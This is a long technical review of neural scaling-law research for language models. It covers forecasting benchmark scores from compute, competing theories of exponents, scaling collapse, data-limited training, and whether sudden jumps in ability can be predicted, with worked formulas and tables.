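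More computation fixed many of these failures, which supports people who believe in scale, but the episode favors the sceptics on forecasting. Anyone who had extended the downward trend on those six tasks would have predicted the wrong direction, despite having data covering five orders of magnitude. The contest can't show how common such reversals are, because it was designed to find failures. However, Lourie and colleagues counted inverse and nonmonotonic curves among ordinary benchmarks that nobody had designed to produce them.

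### The GPT-4 forecast

There was also a notable success in the same period. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of its performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The forecasts came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, the formula was

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a·C^(−k)

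OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than forecast. OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

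This is strong evidence that a score on a task can be predictable, because OpenAI extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute and committed itself in advance, so it couldn't choose a formula afterwards to fit the result. But the result is narrow, because the formula uses the average logarithm of the pass rate, which isn't the same as the benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a rate of 10%. Grouping the problems by difficulty reduces this gap. The result is also limited to problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, because OpenAI couldn't estimate lower pass rates.

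The success also depended on keeping conditions constant. OpenAI had spent much of the project developing training methods that behave predictably as models grow, and it trained the small models in a similar way to the large one. This fits the sceptical view, which allows good forecasts within a single training recipe. Outsiders can't tell how far the curve applies to other recipes, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or training compute.

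### A formula that goes straight from compute to scores

The most detailed reply to the sceptics comes from researchers at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They left loss out of the forecast altogether and related the score on a benchmark directly to training compute:

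−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training compute, and each benchmark has its own A and α. The main test used 20 training tokens per parameter throughout. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

With four options and a guessing rate of 25%, for example, a score of 40% becomes 20%.

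This law has the same shape as the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain sudden jumps. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, Q stays near zero at first, rises most steeply at about 37%, and then levels off towards 100%. Plotting log(−log Q) instead gives a straight line with slope −α. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped curves as failures of a linear law, so part of the disagreement with them may come from the choice of formula. Krajewski and colleagues chose the form because it fitted, and they offer no theory of why it fits.

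HumanEval shows how the law works. The published table of coefficients doesn't match the equation as printed, but taking its column A as e^(−α) and its column alpha as log A gives, with natural logarithms,

−ln Q ≈ 7,785/C^0.175

At 6 × 10^21 operations, C^0.175 is about 6,540, so −ln Q is 1.19 and Q is e^(−1.19), or 30%. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces −ln Q by about a third. The last column of the table below comes from a more flexible formula, with a break in it, that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to the same scores.

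| Training compute (operations) | −ln Q | HumanEval score from the law | Score from the formula with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.44 | 9% | 9% |
| 10^21 | 1.63 | 20% | 19% |
| 6 × 10^21 | 1.19 | 30% | 30% |
| 3.8 × 10^22 (the largest models) | 0.86 | 42% | 40% |
| 10^25 (beyond the data) | 0.32 | 72% | 56% |

These coefficients come from a fit to all the models, so the table shows the shape of the curve but doesn't test a forecast. To test forecasts, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average miss was 4.7% of the true score, or about two percentage points. The miss was 5.1% on HumanEval and 9.7% on mathematical word problems, and the full range was from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a harder programming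 test.

They also tried the usual method, which forecasts the loss on the correct answer and then converts it into a score. Its average error was more than three times as large as the direct law's. They attribute this to errors in the first step that grow in the second. A forecast of ability from loss can thus fail at the conversion even when both relations look good separately.

### What the reply leaves standing

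Krajewski and colleagues show convincingly that scores on popular benchmarks can follow a simple curve when one laboratory keeps its methods fixed. This undermines any claim that task scores are unpredictable in general, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that the curves are local, as the last row of the table shows. The two formulas agree to within about two points wherever there are data, and their average errors on the held-out models were almost the same (4.7% and 5.0%). At 10^25 operations, about 265 times the compute of the largest models in the study, they differ by 16 points. As compute grows without limit, one approaches 100% and the other 57%. The experiments give little basis for choosing between them.

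Assuming a perfect final score causes a similar difficulty. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabeled questions, so no model should reach 100%. When Krajewski and colleagues instead estimated the maximum score from the data, they got a plausible 91% for HellaSwag but 51% for WebQS, a set of factual questions, and they consider the WebQS estimate unlikely to be correct. The maximum is hard to estimate from models that still score far below it.

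Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed turns out to be a less serious restriction. For loss, Gadre and colleagues explain why. Take the two-part formula from the start of the subject, L = L0 + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), assume that α and β are equal, and write M for the ratio D/N. Since C = 6ND,

N = (C/6M)^(1/2) and D = (CM/6)^(1/2)

Substituting these gives

L = L0 + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

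where η is α/2, and a and b are A and B multiplied by 6^η. The ratio M changes the coefficient but not the exponent, so models trained at different ratios should form parallel lines on logarithmic axes. Gadre and colleagues found nearly parallel lines for ratios from 20 to 640, though a ratio of 5 gave unreliable results. From runs that used a 300th of the compute, they forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%.

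Krajewski and colleagues similarly extended the scaling law for task scores, replacing A/C^α with separate terms for parameters and tokens. Its predictions were off by an average of 6.4% on held-out models, which included every run at the highest token-to-parameter ratio, 160.

Training data matters more. The main experiments used a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, performance on programming and mathematics fell to chance, while eight other benchmarks still followed the law, but with coefficients that had to be fitted again. The form of the law therefore held for those eight when the data changed, but a forecast also needs the coefficients, which are specific to one mixture.

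They also left out of the fit any model that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because such scores are noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. The law can forecast how an ability will improve once it has begun to show, but it can't forecast performance on a task where every available model still scores near chance. Many of Lourie and colleagues' irregular tasks may be of this kind, in which case the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

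Krajewski and colleagues tested 12 popular benchmarks using one standard transformer design and one training recipe, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They warn that collections of mixed or all-or-nothing tasks may still show steps or reversals. Their forecasts extended 6.7 times beyond the fitted range, while OpenAI's extended a thousandfold but covered only one benchmark. Neither result shows that a developer could forecast performance on an arbitrary task a thousandfold ahead.

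### When loss is a guide to ability

Differences in training data help explain the conflicting results. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on a correspondence between loss and ability that holds only among models trained on the same data. Those models can differ in size, architecture, hyperparameters and how they divide text into tokens.

This accounts for the reversals between C4 and RedPajama, since those models had learned from different text. It also fits a side result from Krajewski and colleagues, who used a single training mixture. Loss on any of several kinds of web text tracked their models' scores on easy science questions almost perfectly, so the choice of text for measuring loss hardly mattered. An ability can depend only on loss even if the relationship isn't a straight line, as when scores stay at chance until the loss is low enough.

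Lourie and colleagues checked the correspondence on a few easy tasks, using small models of two designs: pre-norm, which rescales the network's internal signals before each layer's main calculation, and post-norm, which rescales them afterwards. Accuracy plotted against loss followed a common trend for both designs. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because harder tasks show no signal at that size. The weight-decay experiments described earlier are another reason for caution, since some models with lower loss did worse after further training.

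Forecasting far ahead is difficult even when the data is fixed. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs on their small models. The curves agreed well near the scale of those runs but diverged beyond it, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. At a large enough scale, comparing two designs means comparing their irreducible losses, which are poorly known.

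When Lourie and colleagues let pre-norm and post-norm each have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they required both designs to share one value, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the held-out models about equally well. Lourie and colleagues prefer pre-norm because it did better where they had measurements and was easier to tune, and they recommend this kind of judgment over pure extrapolation.

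They restrict their advice to research that improves a model without changing its data. Developers also improve models by changing the data, and in that case a lower loss on some chosen text may not mean a better model. A developer could instead fit a separate law that predicts task scores from compute for each candidate dataset, as Krajewski and colleagues did for C4. But that requires a series of training runs on every dataset, with models large enough to score above chance on the tasks that matter.

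## How far the same law holds across architectures, data and kinds of task

Researchers who call scaling laws universal can mean three different things. The strongest claim is that the exponent b is the same everywhere, so that architecture and data change only the coefficient a and the floor L0. A weaker claim is that the training curves of small and large models have the same shape after rescaling, whatever the exponent. The weakest is that a single formula with enough adjustable constants can fit every case, but developers can't use it to predict a new case until they have measurements to fit.

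Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, write that the slope of a learning curve "is not universal" but that they establish "the law's universality". They mean that the same mechanism sets the slope in many settings, though the slope itself varies. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes scaling laws as mainly a guide to dividing compute between model size and data. That use doesn't require universality, because a developer needs only a law that holds for its own models.

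### Three mechanisms that would fix the exponents

Liu and Gore make the strongest claim of generality, at least for current language models. They split the reducible loss into three parts and argue that each falls at a rate that barely depends on the data.

One part of the loss comes from incomplete training. A language model's last step, softmax, turns raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Often one token is much likelier than the rest, so training has to push its probability close to 1, and the training signal weakens as the probability gets closer. Liu and Gore argue that this part of the loss falls as τ^(-1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Once it has halved, it is falling 16 times more slowly. If each step uses new text and the settings are well tuned, τ grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, D, so this part also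 falls as D^(-1/3).

Another part of the error comes from the model's limited width, m, which is the number of values it uses to represent a token at each layer. The model has to represent far more than m concepts, so they overlap and interfere with each other, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions in m-dimensional space have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and Liu and Gore expect the error from this interference to fall as 1/m too.

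The remaining part depends on depth, the number of layers ℓ. Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers make similar small corrections instead of building on each other in a hierarchy. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging them reduces the error as 1/ℓ. (If the layers were instead tracing a smooth process step by step, the error would fall as 1/ℓ³, but the measurements favor averaging.) Together these give

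L = L0 + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

The three coefficients c absorb everything specific to the data and the design.

To get a law for model size, Liu and Gore use the fact that a large transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the depth is then N/(12m²), and the last two terms become

c_m/m + 12·c_ℓ·m²/N

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m³ = c_m·N/(24·c_ℓ). The best width and depth therefore both grow as N^(1/3), and both errors shrink as N^(-1/3). With eight times as many parameters, a developer can double both width and depth, which halves both errors.

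The loss is now L0 + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3). Since C = 6ND, multiplying the last two terms together gives c_N·c_D·(6/C)^(1/3), which the budget fixes. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so at the best split each term is the square root of that product:

L = L0 + 2·(c_N·c_D)^(1/2)·(6/C)^(1/6)

This is the one-sixth power of compute. According to Liu and Gore, the frequencies of words, facts or skills in the training text affect c_N and c_D but not the exponent. This is the sharpest difference between their account and the quantization model.

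### How well the exponents fit

Liu and Gore mostly fitted their formulas with the exponents fixed at the theoretical values. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

| Models | Measurements | Left out | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 13 checkpoints from each of 8 models | The first one or two checkpoints; for width and depth, also the two smallest models | Time 0.31 to 0.37 |
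| Chinchilla | 245 data points | The 10 with the least training text | Data 0.34 ± 0.01; width 0.87 ± 0.06; depth 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 404 data points | The 80 with the highest loss | Data 0.349 ± 0.009; model size 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The theory predicts exponents of 1/3 for time, data and model size, and 1 for width and depth. All the fitted values are close, which is impressive given that different groups trained the three model families. But two of the gaps are large relative to the stated uncertainty. Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below 1, and Farseer's model-size exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3.

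Liu and Gore removed data points from models with too little training, which is reasonable because those models have not yet reached the power law. For Chinchilla and Farseer, however, they fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and then chose the cut-off that gave the smallest uncertainty in the coefficients. This favors a subset that the theory fits well, and they used the same subset to test whether freely fitted exponents would agree with the theory. For Farseer, the cut-off removed a fifth of the data. The Pythia evidence on width and depth is also thin, because it comes from fitting a formula with three constants to only six models.

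The coefficients are less stable than the exponents. In this theory the best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, and cubing magnifies any error. Liu and Gore obtain about 60 ± 38 for Pythia, 36 for Chinchilla and 21 for Farseer. Their other fit to Chinchilla, which uses the total number of parameters instead of width and depth, implies 24. A developer who accepted the exponents would still have to measure the coefficients to decide how to split compute between model size and data.

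All three families are ordinary transformers that predict text. Liu and Gore expect the exponents to hold in newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but they present no measurements of these designs. They call the idea a hypothesis and think other sets of exponents may exist.

### The case for exponents that depend on the data

Bi and Calhoun reach the opposite conclusion about exponents by studying kernel regression, a method that predicts a value for a new example from its similarity to the training examples. They argue that the method has little to learn beyond the first few directions if most of the variation in the data lies along them, but always has more to learn if the variation is spread over a long tail of minor directions. They assume that the variation along the i-th direction falls off as a power law, with β setting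 the steepness. (They print the assumption as i^(-1/β), but their results need i^(-β).) They call a flat tail redundant.

The method has a setting λ that controls how much it smooths its predictions. With n examples, its avoidable error is roughly

λ^(2s) + (σ²/n)·λ^(-1/β)

Here s measures how well the leading directions capture the thing to be predicted, and σ² is the amount of noise. Too much smoothing increases the first term, because the method misses real detail. Too little increases the second, because it fits the noise. The two balance when λ^(2s+1/β) is proportional to 1/n, and substituting this value of λ gives an error proportional to n^(-α), where

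α = 2s/(2s + 1/β)

If s is 0.1, a flat tail with β = 1.2 gives an exponent of 0.19, so halving the error takes 36 times as much data. A steep tail with β = 3 gives an exponent of 0.38, so halving the error takes about six times as much.

Bi and Calhoun also prove that a mixture of sources follows the source with the flattest tail. They prove too that changing how a model represents the data doesn't change the exponent, as long as the change is reversible and doesn't stretch or shrink any direction without limit. Hestness and colleagues likewise found that better architectures lowered the error curve without making it steeper. So in both theories architecture has little influence on the exponent, but they disagree about whether data can change it.

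The proof covers squared error in a method much simpler than a language model. Bi and Calhoun extend it to transformers by assuming that the same kind of tail governs transformer training. Still, this view makes it easier to explain why the exponent that Henighan and colleagues measured for the same pictures fell from 0.19 to 0.10 as the resolution rose.

Liu and Gore offer a possible way to reconcile the two theories, which may each be right about a different stage of training. Their mechanism applies only once a model has learned to make confident predictions. Earlier in training, when its predictions are spread over many tokens, the exponent could depend on the data. They cite a theory based on the statistics of language that predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, in line with early training. But a defender of fixed exponents could then attribute almost any contrary measurement to too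 little training, unless someone says in advance when a model has trained enough.

### One curve for models of different sizes

The claim about shape is better established. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, compared the whole course of training in models of different sizes. They trained each model for its compute-optimal length, T, and defined a rescaled loss

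ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − L0)/(L(T) − L0)

where x is the fraction of training completed. The formula subtracts the irreducible loss and divides what is left by its final value, so every curve ends at 1.

For example, suppose L0 is 1.7. A small model has a loss of 2.5 halfway through training and 2.3 at the end, while a large one has 2.1 and 2.0. The rescaled loss at the halfway point is 0.8/0.6 for the small model and 0.4/0.3 for the large one, or about 1.33 for both. If the rescaled losses match like this at every point in training, the curves have collapsed onto a single curve.

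Qiu and colleagues found such a collapse in transformers that predicted small generated images piece by piece or the next move in recorded chess games, and in simpler networks trained on an artificial task. The transformers were small, with about 10 to 80 million parameters. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the rescaled curves of different-sized models differed less than the raw curves of a single model trained with different random seeds. This happens because a run whose loss is slightly high by chance late in training also tends to finish with a slightly higher loss, so dividing by the run's own final loss removes most of the chance variation.

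A short calculation explains the basic effect. Suppose that the learning rate is constant and, in suitable units, the loss after t tokens is

L = L0 + t^(-μ) + N^(-ν)

Minimizing this for a given compute gives μ·T^(-μ) = ν·N^(-ν), so the two parts of the final reducible loss have a fixed ratio, r = ν/μ, at every size. Substituting this into the definition of the rescaled loss gives

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(-μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

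N cancels, so if both exponents are 1/3, the reducible loss halfway through training is 13% above its final value for a model of any size.

The same calculation works for any pair of exponents, so a collapse is not evidence that chess, images and text have the same exponents. Each dataset and each learning-rate schedule has its own curve. Models within one series share a curve shape, but only if the experimenters scale the settings correctly. In the chess experiment, the best amount of training data grew as model size to the power 1.02, nearly in proportion, as it does for text. When Qiu and colleagues used a power of 1.2 instead, the curves separated. The curves also separated in the artificial task when every model had the same learning rate, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical.

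Qiu and colleagues recommend the collapse as a test of whether a developer has scaled a series of models well. The test is sensitive, but also treating the collapse as a law of nature risks circular reasoning. If curves that fail to collapse count as proof of bad settings, no experiment could count against the law. These experiments did provide independent evidence of bad settings, because the altered settings also led to somewhat worse final losses in the larger models.

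### Forecasting a whole training run

Researchers at Meta turned the collapse into a forecasting method. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, combined it with the usual law for the final loss:

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x))·K + Φ(x)·(L0 + a·C^(-b))

Φ(x) is the shared curve, which falls to 1 at the end of training, and K is a fitted constant. At x = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary scaling law. At any earlier fraction of training it is also a power law in C, with a different coefficient and floor but the same exponent, so every checkpoint can be used to estimate b, not just the last. Bu and colleagues also leave out the first few hundred steps, before training is stable.

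They fitted the formula to mixture-of-experts models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and used it to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout training. The error was always below 0.5%. However, the extrapolation was modest. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.8 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and with their exponent of 0.091, that lowers the reducible loss by only 9%. An error of 0.5% is therefore a small but noticeable part of the predicted improvement.

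The breadth of the results is more convincing than that one forecast. The curves also collapsed for ordinary transformers, for two optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters), and for models with up to 14 billion parameters that handle both text and images. For the text-and-image models, the curves collapsed for text loss, image loss, average accuracy on eight text benchmarks, and scores for generated pictures, with a few outliers among the individual benchmarks. Bu and colleagues also applied the method to DataDecide, whose models range from 10 million to a billion parameters and cover 25 collections of training text. On the collection they examined most closely, the average error was between 0.3% and 1.3%, depending on the test text, and the largest error was about 7%.

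These results depend on a recipe. Within one series, Bu and colleagues require:

- a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters;
- the same optimizer, and a learning-rate schedule of the same shape;
- a learning rate and weight decay that both shrink as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, or at least a constant value for the two multiplied together and by T;
- models that are large enough, meaning at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or 1 billion at 100.

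They also recommend a fixed ratio of width to depth and, for mixture-of-experts models, a fixed number of experts. An earlier study found only weak scaling collapse in mixture-of-experts models, which may reflect how much the recipe matters. The size requirement can't be a general threshold, since Qiu and colleagues saw a very tight collapse in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

Sceptics who see scaling laws as local fits could accept nearly all of this, since it holds within a fixed recipe. The new finding is that the same pattern can hold across series with different architectures and optimizers, as long as both stay fixed within each series.

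### Microsoft's largest model

The longest extrapolation that Bu and colleagues attempted uses a series of models from Microsoft. The company builds such series, which it calls scaling ladders, to choose designs before an expensive run, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling-focused framework" of this kind for an earlier model with a trillion parameters. The newer ladder has five small models, which Bu and colleagues estimate at 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters (those in use for any one token). At the top is MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 80 billion active, trained on 50 trillion tokens. Microsoft's law for the final loss is

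L = 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10^22)^(-0.177)

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-0.177), or 0.665, so it removes about a third:

| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.428 | 1.124 |
| 10^23 | 0.285 | 0.981 |
| 10^24 | 0.189 | 0.885 |
| 10^25 | 0.126 | 0.822 |
| 2.4 × 10^25 (MAI-Base-2) | 0.108 | 0.804 |

The last row estimates compute as C = 6ND, counting only active parameters. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute, compared with 64 times for an exponent of 1/6.

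Bu and colleagues assumed this law and fitted only the shape of the curve, using the small models and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints. Their forecast for the other 92 was off by 0.34% on average and by 0.68% at most, and it came within 0.3% of the final loss. The extrapolation from the small models covers a factor of about 130 in compute. An error of 0.3% in the total loss is about 2% of the reducible loss, and about 13% more compute would reduce the loss by the same amount.

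How impressive this is depends on how Microsoft fitted its law. Bu and colleagues don't say whether the data included the finished run of MAI-Base-2. If it did, the law was fitted partly to the final loss, so coming within 0.3% of that loss was not a forecast. The shape of the curve between the early checkpoints and the end would still be a real test. It would also be notable that a single power law closely fits models 130-fold apart in compute, but that is a pattern found after the fact.

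### Why the exponents are hard to compare

Microsoft's exponent of 0.177 is close to Liu and Gore's 1/6 (0.167), but Bu and colleagues measured only 0.091 in their own models. With these exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 33%, 32% and 19% respectively. Microsoft used 625 tokens per active parameter and Bu and colleagues used 20, but if Liu and Gore are right, this difference can't explain the gap, because the ratio changes only the coefficient when the exponents for parameters and data are equal.

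An error in estimating the floor L0 could explain why Bu and colleagues found a lower exponent than Microsoft. Suppose Microsoft's curve is correct, and someone measures the loss at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations but assumes that L0 is 0.4 instead of 0.696. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes then gives an exponent of 0.087, half the true value. Yet the fitted curve gives losses of 1.119, 0.989 and 0.882, all within 1% of the real ones. The error becomes visible only at larger scales, such as that of MAI-Base-2, where the fitted curve gives 0.766 and the true one 0.804. Bu and colleagues estimated L0 and the exponent b together from models that spanned about a factor of 12 in compute, so their low exponent is weak evidence against 1/6. Microsoft's exponent is likewise only weak evidence for 1/6, although a wider range of compute helps.

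The losses also measure different things. Microsoft's is a weighted average over several kinds of text, and its models saw some of their training data more than once. Bu and colleagues trained their main series on educational web pages. If exponents depend on the data, the two exponents should differ for that reason alone. Units matter less, because converting from one fixed unit to another rescales a and L0 but leaves b unchanged. Measuring loss in bits per byte, as the company Magic does in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, also removes the effect of differences in how models divide text into tokens.

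Losses from different laboratories would be comparable if they were measured on the same text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading laboratories report how well their models predict a shared collection of text. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft was the first to respond, with a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, and that OpenAI's figures ran from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. To make exponents comparable, each laboratory would also have to publish a series of models trained in the same way.

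### Designs that help more at larger scale

If a better design lowers a but leaves the exponent b and L0 unchanged, it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Developers can check this without agreeing on L0. For example, when b is 1/6, a design that cuts a by 10% reaches any given loss with 0.9^6, or 53%, of the compute the old design needs.

Many people believe real improvements don't behave like this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many innovations do little for small models, or even harm them, and help more as compute grows. In Davidson's made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design has the same effect as 1.1 times the compute at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. On a power law, this growing advantage amounts to a larger exponent, which in this case would rise by about 11%, from 0.167 to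 0.185.

This directly conflicts with the idea that design changes only coefficients, but it is difficult to settle with existing fits. A difference of 0.02 in the exponent is much smaller than the error that a wrong estimate of the floor can cause. Over five orders of magnitude, however, it amounts to a factor of nearly four in compute, so two developers could disagree about something of great practical importance even though both theories fit the curves they have.

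### Chess, recommendations and scarce data

The evidence is patchier outside text and images. The chess result of Qiu and colleagues concerns predicting the moves people made, which differs from playing well. A perfect predictor of ordinary players would reproduce their mistakes, so a lower loss need not mean a stronger player. Its irreducible loss would come from the variety of human choices. The experiment extends the pattern to a new kind of sequence, but a scaling law for chess skill would have to relate compute to results against opponents.

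Recommendation systems, which choose what to show a user, are further from language. *Predictable Scaling* (Zhong, 2026) used scaled-down versions of two such models to predict which proposed changes would improve the full-sized ones. The small versions correctly ranked the changes that mattered and used 79% to 88% less compute. The simplest method used the small model's result directly, without fitting a curve, and its error was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A more elaborate statistical method reduced the average error by about another 15%. The experiment is good evidence that small models can stand in for large ones in this field, over a roughly five- to eightfold range of compute. It is much weaker evidence for a power law, because a developer hardly needs one to make predictions over that range.

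None of these studies trained a model to control a robot or to predict the properties of proteins, so their agreement doesn't show whether the same laws hold there. Data shortages are likely to be more serious in such fields than in text, because people have to produce much of the data with physical robots or laboratory experiments. When data runs short, a developer has to train on the same data repeatedly, and larger models can then stop improving.

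Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, give a formula for this situation. If a model makes R passes over U different tokens, its loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

E is the irreducible loss, and the next two terms are the usual additions to it from limited model size and training. The last term is the loss from overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. This term is zero on the first pass through the data, but from the second pass on it grows with model size, so adding parameters can raise the loss.

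Vegesna and colleagues report that with earlier training recipes, more compute on a fixed dataset eventually made the loss worse. They kept the loss falling by using much stronger weight decay in larger models and by averaging the predictions of several models. The averaging adds a fifth term to the formula, which brings the number of constants to 14, compared with five in the usual law for parameters and data. The result supports both sides of the argument about generality, because a smooth formula describes the new conditions but the old one did not, and nobody could have found the extra constants without new experiments. Their rule for choosing the settings still worked at 16 times the compute used to fit it. They also extrapolate the law very far beyond the evidence, to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, about 4,000 times the compute of MAI-Base-2, and conclude that the best group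 of models would have over 300 parameters per token.

### Brains and computation in general

Scaling laws describe systems that learn from varied data, and the researchers who measure them carefully tune each system for its size. Many other uses of computation follow quite different rules. When a computer searches for a secret key by trying possibilities at random without repeats, its chance of success rises in direct proportion to the number tried. Once a computer has added two numbers, further computation gains nothing. Microsoft AI stated the claim for scaling in its widest form, without these conditions, in the keynote address *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026): "Intelligence is now a function of compute." This is a defensible summary of what has happened to language models since 2020, but it is false as a general statement about computation.

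Brains do learn from varied data, so they are a more interesting case. Vegesna and colleagues estimate that a person has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, which they count as parameters, and learns from about 200 million tokens of language. That is one token per 500,000 parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' rule is 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio 10 million times as high.

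Putting the human figures into a law fitted to language models shows how badly it transfers. With the constants that Liu and Gore obtained for Chinchilla,

L = 1.762 + 374/(10^14)^(1/3) + 1,076/(2 × 10^8)^(1/3) ≈ 3.6

Nearly all of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of text, and the enormous number of parameters hardly matters. By this formula, a person should predict text about as well as a 66-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens. If a token is about four characters long, the predicted loss of 3.6 is 1.3 bits per character, whereas Gwern quoted about 0.7 for people.

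The comparison is crude. A connection between nerve cells may do more or less than a parameter, and people also learn from sight, sound, touch and conversation, which the 200 million tokens don't include. Evolution may have built in much of what a language model has to learn. The comparison also applies the formula far outside the range of its data. Any of these could explain the difference, and each is a reason to think that constants measured in transformers don't apply to brains.

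The usual method probably can't show whether brains follow a power law with different constants. That method needs a series of learners that differ in size and training but in little else, and species with larger brains also differ in their bodies, senses, lifespans and upbringing. Fitting a curve across species would therefore compare learners that followed different recipes, and changing the recipe is enough to move the curve for language models.

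## Whether a jump can be foreseen from smaller models

Suppose every model a developer has trained scores 25%, the result expected from guessing, on a test with four options per question. The next model might also score 25%, or it might score 60%, and the developer can't tell which from the existing scores. OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4 avoided this difficulty because it covered only programming problems that the small models could sometimes solve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues wrote in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that no known method could predict when models would rise above chance if all the available models still scored at chance.

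According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took the idea of emergent abilities as evidence against forecasting. Researchers have still tried to forecast these abilities. Some fit curves that allow for a sudden bend, some look for signals too faint for ordinary tests to detect, and others use information from different models or tasks.

### Curves with a built-in break

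Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the power law so that its slope can change. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b·x^(-c0)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c1·f)

Here y is the error or loss, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as parameters, data or compute. The constants have these roles:

- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows.
- b sets the level of the curve before the break.
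- c0 is the exponent before the break.
- c1 is the change in the exponent at the break.
- d is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- f sets how gradual the break is, and a small f makes it sharp.

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c0. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f). Raising that to the power −c1·f gives (x/d)^(−c1), so the exponent becomes c0 + c1. If small models only guess on a task, c0 is zero and a + b is the error rate from guessing.

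The formula also shows why sharp breaks are hard to predict. The table gives the error as a share of the error from guessing, for an example with a = 0, c0 = 0 and c1 = 2.

| Scale | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of d | 83% | 100% |
| Half of d | 44% | 99.98% |
| d | 25% | 87% |
| Twice d | 11% | 25% |
| Ten times d | 0.8% | 1% |

If the break is gradual, a forecaster can already see improvement at a tenth of d. If it is sharp, a model at half of d makes only 0.02% fewer mistakes than guessing would, and a test of four-option questions would need about 35 million questions to distinguish that from luck.

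Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones on published results, fitting each to the smaller scales and checking it on the larger ones. Theirs gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. This is useful for curves that have already begun to bend. They also fitted their formula to the seven smaller GPT-3 models and predicted the largest model's performance well on some tasks. They report that on many others, results vary so much between training runs that a forecaster would need considerably more than seven models.

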